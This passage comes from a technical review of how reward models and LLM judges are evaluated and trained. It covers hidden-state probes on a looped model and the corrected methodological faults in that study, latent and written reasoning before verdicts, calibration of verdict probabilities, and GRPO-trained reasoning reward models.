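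For each reply, Kirin ran the conversation through Ouro and saved the representation after each of the four loops, averaged over the last 384 tokens. This gives four lists of 2,048 numbers. The main probe is a logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' lists:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w · h(A) − w · h(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with r = w · h. In effect, the probe is a scalar reward model whose training adjusts only the reward head.

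Kirin trained it on 32,000 pairs and tested it on 8,000 others. It picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time using the last loop (95% interval, 60.5% to 62.6%) and 60.6% of the time using all four loops together. A larger evaluator with 4.7 million parameters, which reads the token representations from all four loops, scored 64.7% on a separate set of 8,552 pairs. Results were similar on Ouro-RLTT, a version of the model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

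Simple cues don't explain these results. Choosing the longer reply was right on 51.8% of the probe's test pairs, and choosing the reply whose last-loop representation had the larger norm (vector magnitude) was right on 52.9%. A regression on both kinds of cue did no better. The probes may still use length in subtler ways.

Ouro's states thus contain some information about human preference, although the tested probes extract only a modest amount. Noisy labels explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it, because Kirin had earlier put the accuracy of ordinary reward models at 72–75%. Kirin gave that figure when claiming to have beaten those models, a claim Kirin has since withdrawn.

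Kirin also tested whether the model represents preference as a property of each reply or only as a comparison between the two. A linear probe can't answer this, because scoring the difference between two replies is the same as scoring each one and subtracting. Kirin trained two small nonlinear networks instead. One scored each reply separately and reached 64.9%, and the other read both together and reached 65.6%. The interval for the 0.7-point difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4, so the result is inconclusive by the rule Kirin had fixed in advance. In two secondary tests, reading the replies together brought no measurable gain.

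### Three faults in the earlier versions

These numbers come from version 3 of the study, published in November 2026. In version 1, Kirin reported 95.2% for the evaluator and 84.5% for the linear probe. Both figures were wrong, for reasons that apply to any test built on pairs.

The 95.2% came from position bias. Kirin had trained the evaluator with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. When Kirin reran that test on the full set, the evaluator scored 94.9%, but it scored only 19.2% with the preferred reply second. In 75.8% of pairs, it chose the first reply in both orders. The 64.7% comes from scoring each pair in both orders, which removes the effect of order from each score and leaves the effect of content.

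Version 1's check for order effects missed most of the problem, which was a constant bonus for the reply that came first. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. Kirin took this as a good sign, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

The same bonus created a false story about training. In version 1, accuracy peaked after the second epoch (one epoch is one pass through the training data) and then collapsed, and Kirin credited the learning-rate schedule with having stopped training at the right time. Rescoring all five checkpoints removed the peak:

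| Epoch | Accuracy, preferred reply always first | Accuracy, both orders combined | Average order part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The 84.5% came from training pairs that leaked into the test. Kirin had made two rows from each pair: chosen minus rejected, with a positive label, and rejected minus chosen, with a negative one. Because the split was by row, one row of a pair could land in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe has no constant term, so negating the input negates the score, and a probe that got the training row right always got the matching test row right too.

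Leakage instead lowered the accuracy of a second probe, which labeled each reply on its own as chosen or rejected. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training set, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe tended to repeat the label it had learned for that conversation, which was wrong. It scored 21.75%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and Kirin had taken this as evidence that preference exists only as a comparison. With all rows from a pair on the same side of the split, the probe labels 54.9% of replies correctly. When Kirin ranks pairs by this probe's scores, 60.8% of the rankings are correct, close to the main probe's 61.5%.

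The third fault, in version 2, made the probe's measured accuracy too low. The two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair are identical up to the final reply, and Kirin's software shortened long conversations by cutting off the end. At a limit of 384 tokens, this removed the differing text from 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 pairs were identical to begin with. The probe gave both conversations in each of these 649 pairs the same score, and the scoring rule counted every tie as an error, which put accuracy at 56.5%. Giving ties half credit raises accuracy to 60.6%. Accuracy is also 60.6% when Kirin keeps the end of each conversation instead.

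This last fault can affect any preference model with an input limit when responses are long, and counting identical inputs is enough to reveal it. The corrected results are more credible because they passed these checks, but they come from one model family and one dataset.

These results also give little evidence about whether looping helps. Kirin did not train a looped reward model end to end or measure accuracy after each of the four loops. The study compared the last loop with all four together, so both inputs included the last loop. The result suggests that the earlier states add nothing a linear probe can use, but the last state could still be much better than the first, or no better at all. The study also did not compare Ouro with an ordinary model. To find out whether looping helps, a researcher would have to train reward models with different numbers of loops on the same pairs, alongside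 an ordinary model that does as much processing.

### Reasoning in hidden states

A model can also do extra processing without writing text by generating a sequence of internal states before its verdict. Unlike looping, this adds new positions after the responses. It therefore addresses the limits of both reading order and a fixed number of layers, as written reasoning does.

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, built a judge of this kind, called LatentGRM. When a language model writes, it picks one token at each step and feeds that token's embedding back in as the next input. LatentGRM instead averages the embeddings of the most probable tokens, weighted by probability, and feeds back the average. It repeats this until the most probable token is the one that ends the reasoning, and then gives its verdict. The similarly named LatentRM, from *Learning Latent Reasoning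 Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), writes its reasoning as text.

The training data contained 35,612 comparisons, each with a rubric (a list of criteria) and a written evaluation. Yuan and colleagues divided each evaluation into chunks of about eight tokens, preferably ending at a sentence or clause boundary, and trained an encoder to compress the text into one state per chunk. The judge then learned to produce these states itself, followed by the verdict.

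One experiment compared LatentGRM with a judge that writes its evaluation in full, built on the same base model and trained on the same comparisons. With eight billion parameters and a majority vote over five runs, LatentGRM averaged 69.0% over eight sets of preference tests, and the writing judge averaged 68.1%. Almost all of the difference comes from the Focus subset of RewardBench 2, where LatentGRM scored 87.5% and the writing judge scored 81.1%. Both averaged 66.3% on the other seven sets. On Focus, LatentGRM needed about 75 steps per judgment, while the writing judge needed about 695.

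On these tests, a judge could skip most of the forward passes needed to write out its reasoning. The result may not extend to harder problems, since none of the eight sets is devoted to mathematics or code, where a judge is most likely to need many successive steps. The comparison also doesn't show how much reasoning improves performance, because both judges reason before the verdict and differ only in whether that reasoning is compressed.

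Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states affect the verdict. For 398 pairs from RewardBench, they rewrote one rubric criterion to favor a particular response. This moved the log-odds of the verdict toward that response by 4.58 on average. They then restored the original rubric in the prompt but inserted the hidden states the judge had generated under the rewritten one. The log-odds still moved by 2.75, enough to turn an even split into a 94% probability. The states therefore carry information about which response should win, beyond what the judge can read in the prompt.

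In the same experiment, they read out the judge's leaning after each tenth of the sequence and found that the inserted states had more influence as the sequence went on. This comes closer than any of the looped-model studies to varying the amount of hidden reasoning on preference data. But it measures how far a changed criterion moves the verdict, which doesn't show whether the verdict becomes more accurate.

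## Prompting a judge to reason before its verdict

A developer can also get more computation from an untrained judge by prompting it to reason before giving its verdict. In tests on models from 2022 to 2024, this sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, depending on what the judge wrote and how the researchers read its verdict.

### Two prompts for the same pair

Suppose a user asks how long a train journey takes if it starts at 9:40 and ends at 13:15. Response A says 3 hours 35 minutes, which is correct. Response B is longer and friendlier, but says 4 hours 35 minutes. After showing the judge the question and both responses, a developer could add either of these instructions:

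| Prompt | Instruction |
| --- | --- |
| Direct | Which response is better? Reply with one letter, A or B. |
| Reason first | Compare the responses and briefly explain which is better. Then give your verdict on a new line, as A or B. |

With the direct prompt, the verdict should be the first token the judge writes. With the prompt that asks for reasoning first, the judge might subtract the times, get 3 hours 35 minutes and choose A. It might instead start by praising B's tone, and the rest of its text, including the verdict, would then build on that.

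The developer can record the verdict as a letter or as a probability. If q is the probability the model gives to each possible next token, then

P(A) = q(A) / (q(A) + q(B))

If q(A) is 0.54 and q(B) is 0.36, P(A) is 0.60. Recording only the letter makes this pair look the same as one where P(A) is 0.99. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which applies the same formula to yes-or-no verdicts, notes that a single sampled verdict loses most of the information useful for ranking answers.

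### Early results

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's assistant to avoid harmful replies, using a language model's judgments instead of human labels. This judge model read a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful reply. In the reasoning version, the judge's answer began with "Let's think step-by-step", and the prompt included handwritten examples of reasoning.

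The test used 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Reasoning before the verdict significantly improved accuracy for the larger models, which had up to 52 billion parameters.

The judge's probabilities also served as training targets for a preference model, so its confidence levels had to be reasonable as well as its verdicts correct. With the direct prompt, the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Training on these probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned first, it had usually named its choice before the verdict, so the probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses.

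Bai and colleagues corrected this by clamping the probabilities, which means replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. A range of 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a target of 0.99 trains the preference model toward a score gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, while a target of 0.60 trains it toward a gap of about 0.4. Clamping therefore limits the damage from an overconfident label, but it also loses the distinction between slight and strong preferences, since the 40–60% range turns both 0.65 and 0.99 into 0.60.

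The policy trained on clamped reasoning labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on direct labels. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the direct labels came from a pretrained model and the reasoning labels came from one already trained to be helpful.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested more prompts on Google's PaLM 2 Large. They used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled pairs for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. To get reasoning, they first asked the model to explain which response was better. They then gave it the original prompt again, followed by its explanation, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. They did this with the two responses in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

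The base instructions simply asked which response was better, while the detailed ones resembled the guidelines that human raters receive. Some prompts also included worked examples. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the human label:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, direct | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
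| Detailed, direct | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed with two examples, direct | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed with two examples, reasoning | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Reasoning raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points with the base prompt but by at most 0.6 with the detailed one. When the prompt included two examples, reasoning lowered agreement on harmlessness by 2.4 points. The highest agreement on harmlessness, 72.1%, came from the base instructions with two examples and no reasoning. Lee and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning consistently helps, but their results show a consistent gain only for summaries. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

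In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect on mathematics. GPT-4 judged two weaker models' answers to 10 math questions in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. With the default prompt, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of them. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before judging, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate run and then saw its own solution as a reference.

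The default prompt already asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so the test varied whether the judge worked out its own answer, not whether it reasoned at all. In one example, the correct total for a purchase of books was $280, and GPT-4 got it right when asked only to solve the problem. As a judge, it listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but added them up to $295, the wrong total that one of the responses gave. Even when told to solve the problem first, it often repeated a mistake from the responses. Solving the problem in a separate run prevents this because the responses aren't in the prompt. Ten questions are too few to establish that three failures is better than six, but the example shows how a judge's reasoning can go wrong on a problem it can solve.

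Reasoning before the verdict made GPT-4 less accurate on LLMBar, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 419 pairs contains one response that follows the instruction and one that does not. In a subset of 319 pairs, the wrong response is often more polished or engaging. Experts agreed with each other on 94% of a sample, so the correct choice depends little on taste.

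With a few general rules in the prompt, GPT-4 averaged 83.7% accuracy when it answered directly and 80.2% when it reasoned first. Accuracy fell in all five subsets. The share of pairs that received the same verdict in both response orders also fell, from 91.8% to 88.3%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning was often more biased toward the superficially better response. The rules had a larger effect, raising GPT-4's accuracy from 77.2% to 83.7% when it answered directly.

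Accuracy rose to 85.2% when GPT-4 first wrote its own response to the instruction and used it as a reference. Together with the math results, this suggests that what the judge writes before its verdict matters more than whether it writes anything. The judge can check the responses against its own answer, while commenting on the responses can reinforce its initial judgment. However, both results come from GPT-4, and the math test was very small.

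### Scores as a distribution

These studies mostly compared which response the judge chose. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) also tested how reasoning affects the probabilities behind the choice. Their judges were GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. Only Prometheus had been trained to evaluate responses.

Each judge compared responses in three ways: scoring each one separately from 1 to 9, scoring both in one prompt, and naming the better one. In each case it either answered directly or gave a brief explanation first. The test data were RewardBench and 1,132 pairs on which all the human voters agreed, taken from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. A tie earned half a point.

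Wang and colleagues read each score either as the most likely token, as in an ordinary text reply, or as the mean of all possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives response A a 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and response B the same scores with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Using the most likely score, the responses tie at 7. Using the mean, A wins by 7.1 to 6.7.

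The table shows overall accuracy on RewardBench using the mean, first with reasoning and then without it:

| Judge | Scoring separately | Scoring together | Naming the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% / 88.0% | 87.1% / 87.6% | 88.6% / 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% / 79.3% | 72.1% / 76.8% | 74.2% / 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% / 72.1% | 68.1% / 71.0% | 63.9% / 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% / 75.2% | 70.5% / 70.8% | 69.7% / 48.8% |

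Counting the four sections of RewardBench and MT-Bench separately gives 40 comparisons for the two scoring methods. Direct scoring did better in 30, reasoning did better in nine, and one was a tie. Many of the differences are small, especially for GPT-4o.

Most of the gain from dropping the reasoning depends on how the score is read. When the judges scored responses separately, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points using the mean of the judge's score distribution, but only 1.4 points using the most likely score. With the most likely score, GPT-4o was 1.1 points better when it reasoned first. A developer who reads the judge's reply as text would therefore gain little from dropping the reasoning.

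The mean helps largely because it breaks ties. Without reasoning, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean ranked the right response higher in 69% of those. Since a tie already counts as half correct, breaking the ties adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 percentage points. That is nearly all of Llama's gain from 72.2% with the most likely score to 79.3% with the mean.

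The judges' scores varied less after reasoning, so there was less variation for the mean to reflect. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores averaged about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale with reasoning and 0.8 without it. For Llama, the figures were about 0.5 and 0.8.

The results for mathematics and code need caution. When Llama scored responses separately on the Reasoning section of RewardBench, it was right 81.9% of the time without written reasoning and 70.2% with it, even though working through the steps should help most on these questions. Lambert and colleagues warned of formatting clues in this part of the benchmark, which could have let the direct judge do well without checking the answers.

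When the judges had to name a winner, reasoning helped all three smaller models on both test sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that this task is more demanding, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of spread for a small model. Scoring both responses in one prompt avoids much of the problem, perhaps because the two scores act as an intermediate step.

On MT-Bench, Prometheus named the right winner 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it, but reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Guessing would give about 50%, so without reasoning, the judge's probabilities must have favored the wrong response more often than the right one. That suggests a problem with the prompt or output format.

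GPT-4o also ranked whole lists less accurately when it took intermediate steps. Given six responses at once from RM-Bench, it got 69.9% of the implied pairs right when it wrote the ranking directly and 62.4% when it first wrote a verdict on every pair. These verdicts were symbols with no explanation, so the result is more about intermediate judgments than written reasoning.

The study is limited to models from 2024 or earlier, brief explanations, and one reasoning prompt for each way of judging. The judges also generated only one explanation per judgment, choosing the most likely token at each step.

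### How one trace hides uncertainty

A judge that reasons could write many different traces for the same pair, and they may lead to different verdicts. Let x be the prompt with both responses, z a reasoning trace and v a verdict. The judge's overall probability of giving that verdict is

P(v|x) = Σ P(z|x) × P(v|x, z)

where the sum covers every trace the judge might write. P(z|x) is the probability of writing trace z, and P(v|x, z) is the probability of the verdict once that trace is in the prompt.

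In the train example, suppose the judge checks the subtraction in 70% of traces and then chooses A with probability 0.98. In the other 30% it concentrates on B's friendly tone, and chooses A with probability 0.04. Then

P(A|x) = 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.04 ≈ 0.70

A developer who samples one trace sees either 0.98 or 0.04, not the average of 0.70. In this example, about 88% of the variance in the verdict comes from which trace the judge writes, and the other 12% remains once the trace is written. Rerunning the judge won't reveal the uncertainty either if it always picks the most likely next token, because it will write the same trace again.

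*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to use verdict probabilities to find out whether judges had come close to giving a different verdict, that the evidence conflicted. But the judges had to write their reasoning first, and that text had already committed them to a verdict before they gave it. The probabilities were therefore a poor measure of how close the decision had been.

Less spread can be justified. If the trace contains a correct calculation showing that the journey takes 3 hours 35 minutes, the judge should be nearly certain that A is right. Less spread is a fault when the judge is just as certain after a trace that contains no checks.

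Lost spread can also weaken both-order scoring, which relies on the size of each margin. The judge in the earlier example gave A probabilities of 0.83 and 0.29 in the two orders, which average 0.56. If reasoning pushed these to 0.99 and 0.01, the average would be 0.50, and the slight preference for A would disappear.

In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, Llama reasoned first and could then choose either response or declare a tie. When they took its most likely verdict for each order of the responses and then combined the two, accuracy was 56.7%. When they averaged the probabilities across both orders before taking the most likely verdict, it was 73.1%. Llama's probabilities evidently kept some useful spread after reasoning in this setting, more than GPT-4o's did.

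### Restoring the spread

Sampling several traces and averaging their probabilities estimates the sum in the formula directly, but it requires generating every trace. In early results, Bai and colleagues got a small gain from this method, but Lee and colleagues found that it lowered agreement with people. Like voting, averaging can't correct an error that most traces share.

The judge can also write its probability as part of its answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared written probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs, by grouping the predictions and checking how often response A won in each group. The predicted and actual rates differed by an average of 12 percentage points for written probabilities and 27 for token probabilities. Most of the token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2.

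The written probabilities were still sometimes unreliable. In comparisons where the judge gave A an average chance of 69%, A won only 46% of the time. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) likewise found that judges' confidence substantially overstates how often they are right.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead trained probes on the judge's internal states to estimate its confidence. The probes' estimates were better calibrated than either the judge's stated confidence or estimates from several sampled answers, and needed about a tenth of the computation. But probes need access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

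A developer could also go back to the direct prompt and use its probabilities. That avoids relying on a single reasoning trace, but it loses whatever the reasoning would have added. It also isn't equivalent to averaging over traces, because a judge may favor a different response when it answers directly than when it reasons.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

A judge asked for a verdict without reasoning may not begin with one. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini to answer with a single character, but some of them often started explaining instead. Qwen3-8B began with a verdict with the responses in both orders for every pair in LLMBar, but for only 51% of pairs in JudgeBench, which has harder technical questions. When a judge starts explaining, a developer can still compare the probabilities of the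 two verdict tokens in the first position, even though the judge would have written something else there.

Forcing an immediate verdict mostly measured position bias. Across 924 pairs on which a Qwen3 judge did not begin with a verdict in both orders, the forced verdict favored the same position both times in 89.7% of cases, almost always the first. When the judge could write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if it had not reached a verdict by then, the rate was 47.5%.

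Letting these small judges write made them less dependent on order but did much less for their accuracy. The two readings differed in accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten combinations of judge, test set and answer labels, and by 6.7 points at most. Both were close to chance on the pairs where the judge had not committed. This is a limited test of reasoning because the prompt asked for one character, and the judges explained themselves only when they did not follow that instruction.

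It also bears on the results of Wang and colleagues, who made the three open models begin their direct answers with the words that lead up to the verdict. Villuri and colleagues think this could solve the problem but did not test it.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 650 questions and found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Asking judges to write their own grading criteria before comparing responses reduced contradictions between the two presentation orders by 16.1%, while deeper reasoning brought only a minor improvement. These figures don't measure whether the judges' verdicts were accurate.

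The earlier studies had judges give brief explanations, but many newer models have a built-in thinking mode in which they reason at length before answering. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that turning this mode on made Qwen3-4B more resistant to every bias tested.

No published work appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' full comparison on the leading models of 2026. Villuri and colleagues note that leading commercial judges don't expose the token scores needed to calculate a mean, so the comparison would be hard to repeat from outside the companies that make them.

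## Training reward models to reason before judging

Reasoning can help or hurt a prompted judge, depending on what the judge writes, so developers have tried to train judges to write more useful reasoning. Preference datasets typically label each pair but don't include reasoning that leads to the label, so developers usually use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own reasoning and gets a reward when its final verdict matches the label.

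### One training step

The main methods of 2025 all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first used to train models on math problems. It compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Suppose the task is the pair about the train journey, where the label says that response A is better. The model writes eight traces, each ending in a verdict. A trace earns a reward r of 1 if its verdict is A and 0 if it is B. Its advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

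advantage(i) = (r(i) − mean) / standard deviation

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, use groups of eight and calculate the standard deviation by dividing by seven, one less than the group size. If five of the eight verdicts are correct,

mean = 5/8 = 0.625

standard deviation = √((5 × 0.375² + 3 × 0.625²) / 7) ≈ 0.518

advantage of a correct trace = (1 − 0.625) / 0.518 ≈ +0.72

advantage of an incorrect trace = (0 − 0.625) / 0.518 ≈ −1.21

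The update makes the five correct traces more likely and the three incorrect ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Traces with the rarer outcome each get a larger update. For example, if only one trace were correct, its advantage would be +2.47 and the others would each get −0.35. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair, even if all eight are wrong.

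To keep the steps small, the algorithm stops rewarding a change once a trace's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often about 20%, and penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, as in RLHF.

Every token in a trace gets the same advantage, so three sentences about B's friendly tone get +0.72 if the trace still ends with A. A correct subtraction of the times gets −1.21 if the trace ends with the wrong letter.

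### Where the first traces come from

Mahan and colleagues used a simpler method in 2024. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write traces for pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 comparisons, and fine-tuned it on the traces that led to correct verdicts. This did not improve accuracy, which was 67.4% on held-out pairs, against 67.8% with prompting alone. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to pairs of traces, one with a correct verdict and one without, training the model to make the correct trace more likely relative to the other. Accuracy rose to 73.9%, about the same as a Bradley-Terry model's.

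Mahan and colleagues also tried showing a model the label and asking it to justify that choice. On held-out pairs, training on these justifications worked as well as DPO, but on RewardBench the trained judge did worse than the untrained one. They suspect that the justifications were too unlike what the model would have written itself.

Hong and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a stronger open reasoning model, to generate ten reasoning traces for each of about 10,000 human-labeled pairs. For each pair, they kept the longest trace with a correct verdict, which left 6,000 pairs. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate these traces before applying GRPO. On RM-Bench, imitation alone raised accuracy from 63.8% to 75.2%. GRPO left accuracy almost unchanged at 75.1% but cut the average trace from 3,229 tokens to 1,799. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, however, GRPO raised accuracy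 from 74.9% to 81.5%.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed what the judge writes by training a model that first classifies each prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, the model writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion and compares the responses against it. For math, code and similar tasks, it solves the problem itself before choosing the better response. Solving the problem first had also reduced GPT-4's errors in experiments by Zheng and colleagues.

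The base models are Qwen2.5-Instruct with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with versions that could already reason. The Qwen2.5-Instruct models were first trained to imitate about 8,700 traces from stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then trained with GRPO on general, code and math pairs. The stronger models had the label when they wrote the traces, so these traces resemble the justifications that had generalized badly in 2024. Reinforcement learning may have corrected the problem. Mahan and colleagues had seen something similar with traces from GPT-4. Their model's accuracy on RewardBench started at 69.6% and reached 78.3% after two more rounds of training on its own traces.

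The imitation stage may not matter much for a large model. A prompted judge with 32 billion parameters scored 85.8% on RewardBench. GRPO alone raised the score to 89.5%, adding the rubrics and the sorting of prompts raised it to 90.8%, and adding imitation raised it to 91.4%.

Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Model*, used no written traces. They started from versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, and applied GRPO to about 420,000 pairs. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, also applied GRPO directly, using Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and no human preference labels. For 17,000 prompts from real users, a language model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the prompt. For 5,000 math problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer.

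### Gains over judges that do not reason

Four of these five studies include a baseline that trained on the same pairs but gives its judgment without reasoning:

| Reasoning model | Baseline | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahan and colleagues, 8B | Verdict only | 78.9% → 81.9% | Not reported |
| Think-RM, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 78.1% → 86.4% | 68.3% → 75.1% |
| RM-R1, 32B | Verdict only | 90.9% → 91.4% | 75.4% → 79.1% |
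| Reward Reasoning Model, 7B | Verdict only | 80.2% → 82.2% | Not reported |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | Verdict only | 90.4% → 91.2% | Not reported |

Reward models that reason before judging score higher in every comparison, but their gains on RewardBench range from half a point to eight points, and something other than reasoning could explain most of these gains.

The 81.9% in the first row is a majority vote over 32 traces. Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, which is more than the three-point lead, so a single trace may have had no advantage. Their evidence for reasoning is stronger on a second training set of math, code and logic problems. The reasoning judge trained on that set did slightly worse than the baselines on held-out pairs (90.2% against about 94%) but much better on the Reasoning section of RewardBench (87.2% against 70.8% for the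 verdict-only judge). The baselines had apparently learned something specific to the training data.

Think-RM has the largest gain, but it also learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, QwQ-32B, while the Bradley-Terry model was trained on only 6,000 labels. The teacher can't fully explain the gain, though. Hong and colleagues trained another judge on QwQ-32B's short explanations of its verdicts instead of its long traces, and it scored 67.5% on RM-Bench, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model. A vote over 16 such explanations reached only 68.6% and used more than three times as many tokens as Think-RM. Long traces seem to contain something that short explanations lack. Think-RM beat the Bradley-Terry model by 12.8 points on RM-Bench's math pairs but only 0.8 on its code pairs.

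To check directly for the teacher's influence, Chen and colleagues trained a baseline to imitate the stronger models' traces and then to give only the verdict. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and a third benchmark called RMB, it scored 77.8%, compared with 77.4% for the ordinary baseline and 81.2% for RM-R1. More than half of RM-R1's gain comes from RMB, where it scored 73.0% and the ordinary baseline 65.9%. The baselines learned by imitating labels and RM-R1 learned by reinforcement, so the comparison varies the training algorithm as well as the reasoning.

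The cleanest comparison is the one by Guo and colleagues. Neither model had a teacher's traces beyond those behind their shared base model. By section of RewardBench, the results were:

| Section | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 32B, direct | 32B, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Chat Hard | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
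| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |

Reasoning brought large gains on math and code, which is consistent with a single forward pass having too few steps to check an answer. Results in other categories were mixed, with losses of four to five points on Safety for the small model and on Chat Hard for the large one. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of reasoning, because the base models had already been trained to reason at length and the direct judge had to be trained not to.

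Whitehouse and colleagues compare J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same 22,000 pairs. EvalPlanner also reasons before its verdict but learned through DPO, so J1's lead on PPE (5.7 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.7 at 70 billion) is evidence in favor of its training algorithm. The larger J1 can also be compared with DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a scalar model trained on 237,000 pairs. J1 scores higher on PPE's correctness pairs (72.9% to 66.7%) but lower on its human votes (66.3% to 68.3%). This second comparison is only suggestive because the models differ in size, base and data.

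### Rewarding consistency

J1's more distinctive contribution is its method for reducing position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch, and in one version they rewarded the judge only if it was right in both. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9% on PPE correctness and from 42.0% to 45.4% on JudgeBench.

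The judge became more consistent without clearly becoming more accurate. Its average accuracy over the two orders fell from 58.8% to 58.3% on PPE and rose from 57.3% to 58.5% on JudgeBench. The reward mostly turned contradictory verdicts into matching ones, either both right or both wrong.

Another version reads one response at a time and, after reasoning, gives it a score from 0 to 10. No one had labeled individual responses with scores, so training rewarded the model whenever it scored the preferred response higher. When ties and contradictions counted as errors, this version got 53.8% of PPE's correctness pairs right, about ten points more than the best pairwise version of the same size. It tied on 9.4% of pairs, while the pairwise version contradicted itself on 28.7%. Giving half credit for ties and contradictions nearly eliminates the lead, with scores of 58.5% and 58.3%.

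### Correct verdicts and preference likelihood

A reward for correct verdicts and the Bradley-Terry loss train a judge to give different outputs when people disagree. If 69% of people prefer response A, always picking A matches the most labels, so the reward trains the judge to pick A in every trace. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A is 0.69. Static accuracy is the same if the judge's final verdict is the more probable one, but only the Bradley-Terry loss preserves the information that the pair was fairly close.

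GRPO and the Bradley-Terry loss also differ in which pairs they emphasize. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, criticize earlier methods for weighting all pairs equally. That isn't quite true of GRPO, whose advantages are largest in total when about half of a pair's traces are correct. But GRPO gives a pair with one correct trace in eight exactly as much weight as a pair with seven, and it gives no weight to a pair that the judge always gets wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, that last pair would have the strongest effect.

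Feng and colleagues therefore train on the preference likelihood itself. Their model reads one response, writes its thoughts about it, and then gets a question such as "Is this response good?" The probability of "Yes" is the score for that trace. Averaging over all the traces the model might write gives the response's overall score p, and

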